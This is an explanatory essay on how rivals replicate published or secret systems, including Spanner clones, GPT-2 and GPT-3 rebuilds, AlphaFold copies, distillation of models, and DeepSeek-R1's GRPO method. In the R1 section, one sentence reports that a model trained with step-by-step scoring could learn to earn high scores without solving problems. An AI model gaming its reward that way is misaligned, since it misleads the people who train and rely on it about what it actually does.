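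In an example from Cockroach Labs, a transaction commits with timestamp 150. Another starts 50 milliseconds later on a machine whose clock is 100 milliseconds slow, and gets timestamp 100. If the first were the payment and the second the order, a report on the database as of time 120 would show the order without the payment. This can happen only if the two transactions use no data in common, and a program can prevent it by passing the latest timestamp it has seen to the next transaction. Cockroach Labs considers the problem marginal in practice.

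Early versions of CockroachDB had a hidden setting, for anyone with accurate enough clocks, that made writes wait as Spanner's do. The company later removed the setting because it hadn't tested it enough.

The database researcher Daniel Abadi was much less relaxed about such compromises. In the title of his 2018 post, *NewSQL database systems are failing to guarantee consistency, and I blame Spanner*, he criticized newer databases that combine large scale with traditional guarantees. According to Choudhury's *Google Spanner vs. Calvin*, Abadi's main argument concerned databases that copy Spanner's design without its clock hardware.

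Both men had a stake in the dispute. Choudhury was an executive at Yugabyte, whose database was one of those being criticized. Abadi was the lead inventor of Calvin, a rival design that avoids the problem by fixing the order of transactions before they run. *Distributed consistency at scale* (Petrik, 2018) listed FaunaDB among the databases that Calvin had influenced, and Abadi presented his case in *Spanner vs. Calvin* (2018), a webinar for FaunaDB's maker, Fauna. Calvin has a drawback too. Cockroach Labs points out that a program must declare in advance what data a transaction will read and write.

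The dispute is largely about whether the clocks stay within the assumed limit. Spanner can also go wrong if they do not, but Google had records from its own machines showing that faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. Cockroach Labs does not control its customers' machines. CockroachDB shuts down a machine if its clock differs from those of half the others by more than 400 milliseconds, but this check does not catch everything. Cloud providers sometimes pause a running virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) and move it to other hardware. Its clock stops during the pause, which can last several seconds, and afterwards the database may return out-of-date data with no sign of an error. Cockroach Labs' *Clock Management in CockroachDB* (2025) therefore tells users to turn off such moves unless the database can read a hardware clock that keeps running.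 On this point Abadi's worry seems justified, since the guarantee depends on precautions that a user may not take.

### Can anyone now buy precise time?

By April 2025, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and VMware's software for private data centres let customers' machines read a precise hardware clock, but this only partly met CockroachDB's needs. Cockroach Labs advised against using Amazon's and Microsoft's clocks because they do not spread out leap seconds, the extra seconds occasionally added to the official time. The resulting jump could push a machine's clock past CockroachDB's limit on the difference between clocks and shut the machine down. The default limit was still 500 milliseconds, though the company said users who followed its advice could generally halve it.

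Google has sold access to Spanner itself since early 2017. Customers can benefit from its clocks without owning any, but only through Google's service.

### Late papers

People rebuilding these systems also had to wait for the papers. Google's engineers published the MapReduce design almost two years after they wrote the first version. The full Spanner paper came out in 2012, after more than five years of development, though Jeff Dean had mentioned the system in public as early as 2009 (High Scalability, *Google Spanner's Most Surprising Revelation*). CockroachDB reached version 1.0 only in 2017, about ten years after Google started work on Spanner.

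Meanwhile, outsiders were building on designs that Google had begun to replace. By 2012 Spanner stored its data in Colossus, the successor to the file system that Hadoop had copied. Corbett and colleagues reported constant complaints that Google's Bigtable database was hard to use for data with a complex, changing structure. They said at least 300 applications inside Google used another system, Megastore, even though it was slow. Programmers outside Google had used HBase, the open version of Bigtable, for years before they could read about these complaints.

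The delay helped followers somewhat, because a later paper describes a better-tested system. Corbett and colleagues mentioned that they had abandoned an early way of organising copies of data because it was too complex. They also admitted that they had been slow to see that Spanner needed the features of a full database. Outsiders working from a 2009 paper might have started building a design that the team later changed.

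### Former employees

Former employees brought some of the know-how missing from the papers to other companies, as with Cassandra and CockroachDB. Two of CockroachDB's three founders, Kimball and Peter Mattis, had worked on Colossus at Google. According to The Next Platform, all three had used Google's databases and decided to build their own version when they could not get Spanner outside the company.

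It is hard to tell how much this experience helped. CockroachDB took about three years to reach version 1.0, as did Drill, whose builders had not worked on the original. But the comparison is weak because Drill only runs queries, while CockroachDB also has to keep data consistent across distant machines. The founders' experience probably helped most in deciding what not to copy, such as Spanner's reliance on so much other software.

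## Did publishing a model's design let others rebuild it?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company published a paper on the design but held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared misuse. Six months later two master's students at Brown University released a model of the same size and nearly the same quality.

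### GPT-2

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes and released the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the largest in November. The GPT-2 paper described the network, and OpenAI also published some of the training code. It did not release the training text, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it gave few details of how it had cleaned that text.

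Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was the first person to announce a rebuild of OpenAI's GPT-2, in June 2019. Shevlane (2023) describes his attempt in *The artefacts of intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Leahy had hardly used Google's TensorFlow and had never trained a model of this type. He thought OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need" and spent roughly 200 hours on the rest. Google let him use its chips for free, and he trained the model for about a week on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained that Google's documentation was "a sprawling mess".

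His model was the same size as GPT-2 and had nearly the same design, but it performed much worse. The table shows its perplexity on three standard texts. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each point, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

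Leahy, in his *Addendum*, blamed differences in his training setup and settings. Rowan Zellers, a researcher who had built a similar model, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important settings. Leahy had not noticed how weak the model was. He had let training text get into his test text, and he learned the true scores only with OpenAI's help. A badly trained language model still produces text, so this kind of failure is harder to spot than a wrong word count from a faulty copy of MapReduce.

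Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown students, had no experience with language models either, but they started from code that already worked. Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover, a model like GPT-2 that specialised in writing fake news, in less than two months that spring. They held back their largest model too, but published all their training code. *OpenGPT-2* explains that Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues changed this code to match GPT-2's training objective and kept most of Grover's settings. They also used the program for turning text into tokens that OpenAI had released with its smaller models.

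The students had to guess more about the data. They collected web pages from Reddit links with more than three upvotes, extracted the text, and removed near-duplicates, Wikipedia articles, pages in other languages and anything shorter than 128 tokens. They could not find out whether OpenAI had filtered its pages the same way. A sample of OpenAI's data, which became available too late for them to use, contained documents as short as 40 tokens. They wrote to the GPT-2 researchers for clarification but got no answer.

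These differences did not matter much. According to Shevlane, the students' model generally had slightly worse perplexities than the largest GPT-2 but better ones than the second largest. The students estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated.

OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, though it did not say how closely they had matched it. In September the software company Salesforce released a model with 1.6 billion weights. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's caution delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. When OpenAI released the largest version in November, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that motivated people could replicate the results whether or not the company published the model.

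Rebuilding a model like GPT-2 is now within a hobbyist's budget. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), put the original training cost at about $43,000. With his program nanochat, he could train a model that scored higher on a collection of 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. His model is not a copy of GPT-2, because it benefits from seven years of better chips and methods. Other hobbyists had worked out many of those methods in public. The students' replacement data set also stayed in use longer than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month.

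### GPT-3

OpenAI's next model was much harder to rebuild. GPT-3, described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities covered the next two years and looked at nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning they predicted text, used the whole network for every token, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The other two were clearly weaker.

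Meta published the first successful copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Cottier counted 23 months between the two models. On the 14 tests both teams ran, OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average, which only just met his standard for a replication. The table gives his estimates, with the ranges he was 90% sure of in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
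| All computing, including trials and failures | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

A large part of the saving came from Meta's use of a newer Nvidia chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used. Meta also had access to better public software and research. Neither team had DeepMind's later finding about how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Cottier estimates that this finding, from Google's AI laboratory in London, would have cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 by about another factor of three.

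Cottier ranked computing power as the biggest obstacle to building such a model, followed by engineering expertise. He estimated that, on average, a project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. It spent about 31 times as much on computing as it would have cost to collect GPT-3's raw training text. Salaries understate the obstacle of expertise because they leave out the cost of finding people who could debug the training of models with billions of weights.

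The design was not a serious obstacle, because OpenAI had published it. Rethink Priorities' estimates of what particular disclosures were worth are fairly small:

- Knowing all the settings saved about 8% of the total computing cost (1% to 20%).
- The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks (one to six weeks).
- The same lack delayed EleutherAI, a group of volunteers with fewer resources, by about two months (one to six months).
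- The lack of data, and of code to process it, cost EleutherAI about another month (one to ten weeks).

These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on interviews and partly on intuition. Cottier warned that many of his figures could be wrong by a large factor and that he was generalising from a few cases. His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable than the figures, because computing would still cost more than everything else across most of his ranges.

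For the richest laboratories, the most useful thing in the GPT-3 paper was the evidence that such a large model was worth building. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the paper, and published it a year later. Some of DeepMind's work had begun before GPT-3 came out, so the paper strengthened an existing plan. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, it would have taken about six more months (with a range of one to eighteen) for anyone else to discover a model as capable as GPT-3 or the regularities that had led OpenAI to it.

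### EleutherAI and the diffusion cascade

EleutherAI, which Leahy had helped to found in 2020, also set out to replicate GPT-3. It got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights released in early 2022. Cottier considered this an unsuccessful attempt, but a member of EleutherAI's community replied that the group had stopped at 20 billion partly by choice.

If that is right, the case is weaker evidence that volunteers could not go further. Computing still limited their options. EleutherAI had no budget to buy chips. Its first source, a Google programme that gave researchers free computing, could not provide enough to train a model as large as GPT-3. The group then trained GPT-NeoX-20B on machines lent by CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware. The choice to stop and the dependence on donors could both have played a part, and the public record does not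 show how much each mattered.

EleutherAI did get a great deal from other people's releases. It took many of its settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thought saved about a month. OpenAI had not published the software it used to spread GPT-3's training over thousands of chips, but Nvidia had released a program for this purpose, Megatron-LM, in 2019. It started as code for a larger version of GPT-2, and Nvidia's engineers later extended it to models of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI, Meta and several other developers built on it. One of EleutherAI's main contributors found it frustrating to use but very fast.

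Rethink Priorities calls this process a *diffusion cascade*. While one developer keeps a model private, other groups publish smaller models, data sets, software and descriptions of methods. Each release removes part of the work for the next group, until somebody can build something close to the private model. The Brown students had benefited from a short cascade when Grover's code supplied what OpenAI had left out. Secrecy by one developer does little to stop this if the others keep publishing. The 23 months before OPT-175B therefore don't show how hard GPT-3 was to rebuild from its paper alone, because by 2022 Meta had much more than the paper.

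### What Meta's logbook contained

Meta released the code for OPT-175B, along with the more than 100-page logbook its engineers had kept while training the model. The GPT-3 paper had listed the learning rate, the amount of text per step and other settings for each size of model, but it included almost nothing about what the team had done when a run went wrong.

Meta's engineers trained on 992 chips, and over about two months hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. After each failure they tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and continued from the last saved copy of the weights. A team with the GPT-3 paper and only enough money for one uninterrupted run would have run out before finishing.

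The model's error also rose suddenly several times, a sign that training had become unstable. The engineers usually went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a lower learning rate. They had to judge how far back to go and how much to lower the rate. They noticed that certain values in the network's last layer tended to grow just before such a failure, so they chose restart points where those values were still falling. They also lowered the limit on the size of the correction made in one step, from 1.0, the figure in the GPT-3 paper, to 0.3. They tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but it soon failed and they switched back.

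So the engineers started from the published settings but had to change some of them during the run. The laser builders in Collins's study could get this kind of experience only from a colleague with a working laser, but Meta's team showed that people can write much of it down. The logbook is less useful as a guide to what OpenAI knew, because some of the trouble came from Meta's own machines and code, and OpenAI may have had different problems with GPT-3 or solved them in other ways.

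### Protein structures

If computing was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, a model that costs less to train should be easier to rebuild. Programs that predict protein shapes are a good test of this. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know that shape to understand what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

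AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model, won an international protein-structure prediction contest in late 2020 with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. DeepMind trained it on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips in about eleven days. Unlike the Brown students, anyone rebuilding AlphaFold 2 did not have to guess what data the developer had used, because most of it came from a public archive of measured structures.

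Before the full AlphaFold 2 paper was out, a University of Washington group built RoseTTAFold from the outline that DeepMind had presented at the contest. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than earlier methods, and its paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's. DeepMind released its weights and the code for running the model, but not the training code. A group led from Columbia University wrote its own training code, trained a new model from scratch, and released it as OpenFold with the code and training data. The group reported in November 2022, sixteen months after the AlphaFold 2 paper, that OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Biologists could already use AlphaFold 2, so OpenFold mainly helped people who wanted to retrain or change the model.

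DeepMind disclosed less about AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. The paper, published in *Nature* in May 2024, described the method in detail but included no code or weights. Researchers could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions and prohibited commercial work. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code that November and made the weights available to academics on request.

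By then, other groups had built their own versions. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Chai Discovery reported success in 77% of cases on a standard test of how accurately a model places a small molecule in a protein, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 with its training code and a licence that allowed commercial use. They reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's with about a quarter of the computing. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, so a difference of one percentage point means little, but three groups had come close to matching AlphaFold 3 within about six months.

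The open versions have since added features of their own. Boltz-2, from June 2025, also estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, which matters a great deal in drug discovery. The low cost of training helps explain why these groups needed months where GPT-3's followers needed years, but they probably also benefited from public data, a detailed paper, experience with AlphaFold 2, and measured structures to check their results against. Leahy had only some of these advantages, and his GPT-2 run was unsuccessful even though it was cheap, which shows that computing alone is not enough.

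### Can AI agents do the rebuilding?

All these followers had to turn a written description into working code, and AI agents can now do some of that work. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs and editing files, and use the results to decide what to do next. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce recent research from the paper alone.

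PaperBench uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent gets each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It must write its own, including a script that runs the experiments. The testers run this script on a fresh machine and grade the outcome against a list of requirements that they drew up with the paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements, which cover whether the code is right, whether it runs, and whether the results match the paper's.

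The requirements form a tree, and each branch has a weight. If one experiment counts for half of a paper's score and has two equally weighted requirements, an agent that meets one of them earns 25% of the total. Because grading by hand would take experts many hours per paper, another language model does the grading. The designers compared its decisions with those of human graders and found reasonable but imperfect agreement.

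The best agent in the first main test, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 26.0% with different instructions and a limit of 36 hours. Agents did better at writing code than at getting it to run and produce the right results. OpenAI also asked people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning to try a few of the papers. On three papers, their best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The agent was ahead at first because it wrote code very quickly, but it made little progress later. The people overtook it after about a day.

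Those scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026, because they describe models from late 2024 and early 2025, and programming agents have improved a lot since then. The design of the test also limits what a higher score would mean. Its experiments are small enough for a single graphics chip, and its requirements specify what counts as success, which a follower working from a paper usually has to find out. If Cottier's estimates are roughly right, the lack of public code delayed Meta by about two weeks out of 23 months, so an agent that wrote perfect code at once would not have made OPT-175B arrive much sooner. An agent that could also diagnose a failing run on a thousand chips would have saved more time, because it would have replaced some of the expertise that he ranked second only to computing.

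## How do rivals catch up when leading developers publish less?

The GPT-3 paper gave Meta's engineers the model's size, design and main settings, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 states that it gives no details of the model's size, design, hardware, computing, data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such models as its reasons. The report's hundred or so pages are mostly test results and safety work. Rivals still learned from it that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs, so a developer could forecast part of what a large run would deliver before paying for it.

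### What developers now withhold

The entrepreneur Richard Socher told Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, that until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". ChatGPT then showed how much money a company could make by selling a model.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules too. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which covers systems that produce text or images, now had to wait six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing at all. One of them, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company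 releasing "the transformer papers" now. (The transformer is the network design that Google published in 2017 and that OpenAI used to build the models behind ChatGPT.)

DeepMind had motives for withholding research besides protecting its methods. Researchers said it also held back results in which Google's own models did badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

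Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, has the best count of what developers disclose. It uses a list of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so these shares describe only its list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Outsiders can estimate some of what developers withhold. For example, if they know what chips a company used and for how long, they can work out roughly how much computing went into a model.

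Developers are disclosing less, but they have not cut back on releasing weights. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025, after paid access through an interface.

A July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and two colleagues looked instead at scientific papers from 317 AI companies, each worth more than $1 billion. Herald Business reported that 166 of the companies (52.4%) had never led a paper, and that 16 companies accounted for about 60% of all the papers the group had led. Only eight people at OpenAI, which employs about 4,500, had written five or more. The study's main limit is that it does not count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now describe much of their work. OpenAI, for instance, announced its first reasoning model in a blog post. The study also covers only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta, and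 it gives a total for the years since 1998 rather than a trend. It is good evidence that most AI companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but it provides little evidence about whether the leading developers have become more secretive.

### Knowing that a result is possible

A company that sells a model cannot hide that the model works, and this can help a rival decide what to try. Suppose an approach costs $10 million to test and would be worth $30 million if it succeeded. At a 20% chance of success, the expected return is $6 million, which is less than the cost of the test. If another company then shows that something similar works, the rival's estimate of the chance of success may rise to 70%, even if it learns nothing about the method. The expected return is then $21 million, which makes the project worth funding.

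Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals can match a result more easily once someone has shown it is possible. The name comes from the running record that many athletes broke once one had. For example, after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, similarly wrote that Chinese laboratories have plenty of people who are good at solving problems with "a proof of concept elsewhere".

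It is hard to say how much of the speed at which rivals caught up came from knowing that a result was possible, because a team that knows this will also read every hint about the method, hire people who may have worked on it and study the product's output.

### Staff moves

Developers can withhold papers more easily than they can stop employees from leaving for rivals. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Employees who leave are not allowed to take documents or trade secrets, but they still remember which experiments failed.

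Google DeepMind has lost many people to rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still growing, but it hired about two people for each one who left, compared with about twelve in the spring of 2023. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June. In August Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who wrote the MapReduce paper together, left to found a start-up.

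These figures count the people who moved but don't measure what they passed on. Most of the known destinations were companies already at or near the front, so staff moves probably explain why the leading American developers stay close to one another better than they explain how Chinese developers keep up. Lower pay also puts the Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built R1.

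The publication rules may have driven some people away. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with the tighter rules, and his researchers thought the rules might have made the laboratory less attractive to scientists. Current and former staff mentioned large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Nobody has established how much each of these causes mattered. If the rules did contribute, they were partly self-defeating, because a researcher who joins a competitor can explain much more than a paper would have.

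### Independent discovery

Rivals also do their own research. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published GRPO, a method that later became the core of R1's training. It had also found a way to reduce the memory a model needs to read a long text.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects the companies with the most computing power to make most of the discoveries. Testing an idea at scale takes many chips, and AI companies use more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The modern transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

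In January 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot, described its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same week that DeepSeek published R1. Both companies reported that a fairly simple method was enough, without the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need. This suggests that by then any well-equipped laboratory could have found the method. But although the two teams worked independently of each other, both had seen OpenAI's o1, so their work was not fully independent of OpenAI's.

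### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Developers can distill their own models, as OpenAI probably does to make its smaller ones. A rival can distill any model it can pay to use, although American developers' terms of service generally forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

DeepSeek's R1 paper reports a direct test of the technique. The company trained a model made by Alibaba, with 32 billion weights, in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in AIME, an American school mathematics contest, after practising on problems by itself, and 72.6% after training on text written by R1. Smaller models gained less. The table, from figures collected by Epoch AI, also includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Sizes are in billions of weights, and for R1 only the weights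 it uses for each token are counted.

| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Alibaba model trained on R1's text | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| The same, smaller | 14 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| The same, smaller | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

This took only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given level of performance across a broad range of tasks with several times less computing. The evidence for this is patchy, and models trained this way may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. A company that relies on distillation must also wait until the stronger model is on sale, and its developer may decide not to sell it.

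In February 2026 American developers accused others of distilling their models. Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training material for a reasoning model. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models. Google said that one actor had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times, Fast Company Middle East reported.

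The three Chinese companies did not immediately respond to these claims, though DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge about R1. In June, researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, might have been distilled from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not reply when Axios asked for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

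Outsiders cannot check most of this, because only the accusers have the account records. Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much the models improved. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded far less, so they can hardly explain the general quality of its models.

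### Theft

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, while he was involved with technology companies in China, he had copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one supercomputer. Developers seldom publish this kind of detail, and those who followed GPT-3 with their own models had found it one of the hardest things to supply for themselves. The verdict did not depend on whether anyone had built anything from the files, so the case does not show that a rival benefited.

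A dispute between two American companies shows how hard it can be to tell theft from hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 and claimed that OpenAI had recruited xAI's engineers to get its source code and its methods for running data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

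Court cases cover only thefts that somebody noticed and chose to pursue, so they cannot show how much theft helps rivals catch up. A government that obtained a model's details by hacking would also have strong reason to keep it secret.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released a preview version the same day. Before answering, o1 writes a long text in which it works through the problem, tries different approaches and corrects mistakes. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

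In the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and the training program makes whatever earned a reward more likely in future. Scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time for the model to think about each question. OpenAI printed a few complete samples of the reasoning text but did not disclose how it had rewarded the model, what problems it had used or how much computing it had needed. Customers saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the rest.

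A follower therefore had to find out what to reward. Published research suggested two main options. One was to train a second model to score every step of the reasoning, which OpenAI had described in a 2023 paper. The other was to search through many possible continuations, as programs that play Go do. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well enough. With step-by-step scoring, it was hard to define a single step or judge whether it was right, and the model could learn to get high scores without solving the problem. The search had too many possible continuations to explore.

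What worked was to reward only the final answer, using problems whose answers a computer can check, plus a small reward for laying out the text correctly. GRPO turns these rewards into training signals by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The method subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

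- Average: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.25
- Standard deviation: √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43
- Signal for the right attempt: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ +1.7
- Signal for each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ −0.6

The training program then adjusts the weights to make every token of the right attempt more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always. GRPO doesn't need the second large model that older methods used to estimate how well each attempt was going.

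DeepSeek applied this to V3, a model it had finished in December 2024. During training, the share of AIME problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew longer without anyone telling it to write more. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final version, R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand clean examples and later added other rounds of training. It released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 79.2%.

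DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's preview of o1 and less than seven weeks after the full version. OpenAI's lead was longer than these intervals suggest, because it had the method before it released a product. Reuters had reported in July 2024 that the company was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. DeepSeek had also been preparing for longer than the intervals suggest. By September 2024 it had published GRPO and employed engineers who could train very large models, so it had only one problem left to solve.

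How much DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's models remains in dispute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. When R1 went through peer review at *Nature* later that year, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and would have included some text generated by other companies' models. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning text, which makes wholesale copying of that reasoning unlikely, but DeepSeek could still have trained on o1's answers or on the output of older models. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is fairly good evidence that at least part of the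 work was original.

It is also uncertain how efficient DeepSeek was. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, against perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, but it calls the o1 figure speculative, since OpenAI has never published the model's size or the computing used to train it. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely the two methods match. DeepSeek published far more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1, but other groups still had to fill in missing parts when they tried to rebuild R1.

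### Does secrecy lengthen the lead?

If secrecy holds rivals back, they should have fallen further behind as leading developers published less. The closest proxy for this gap is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which come mostly from companies with less computing power.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each score level, it measured how many months passed between the first model of any kind reaching that level and the first open-weight model doing so. From January 2023 to October 2025, the gap averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

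The newer estimate of four months, for January to May 2026, uses a slightly different calculation. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on 18 November 2025. On the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resamples its test results many times, recalculates the scores, and treats the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of these trials. Kimi K2.6 may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro under this rule, which would make its lag shorter. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

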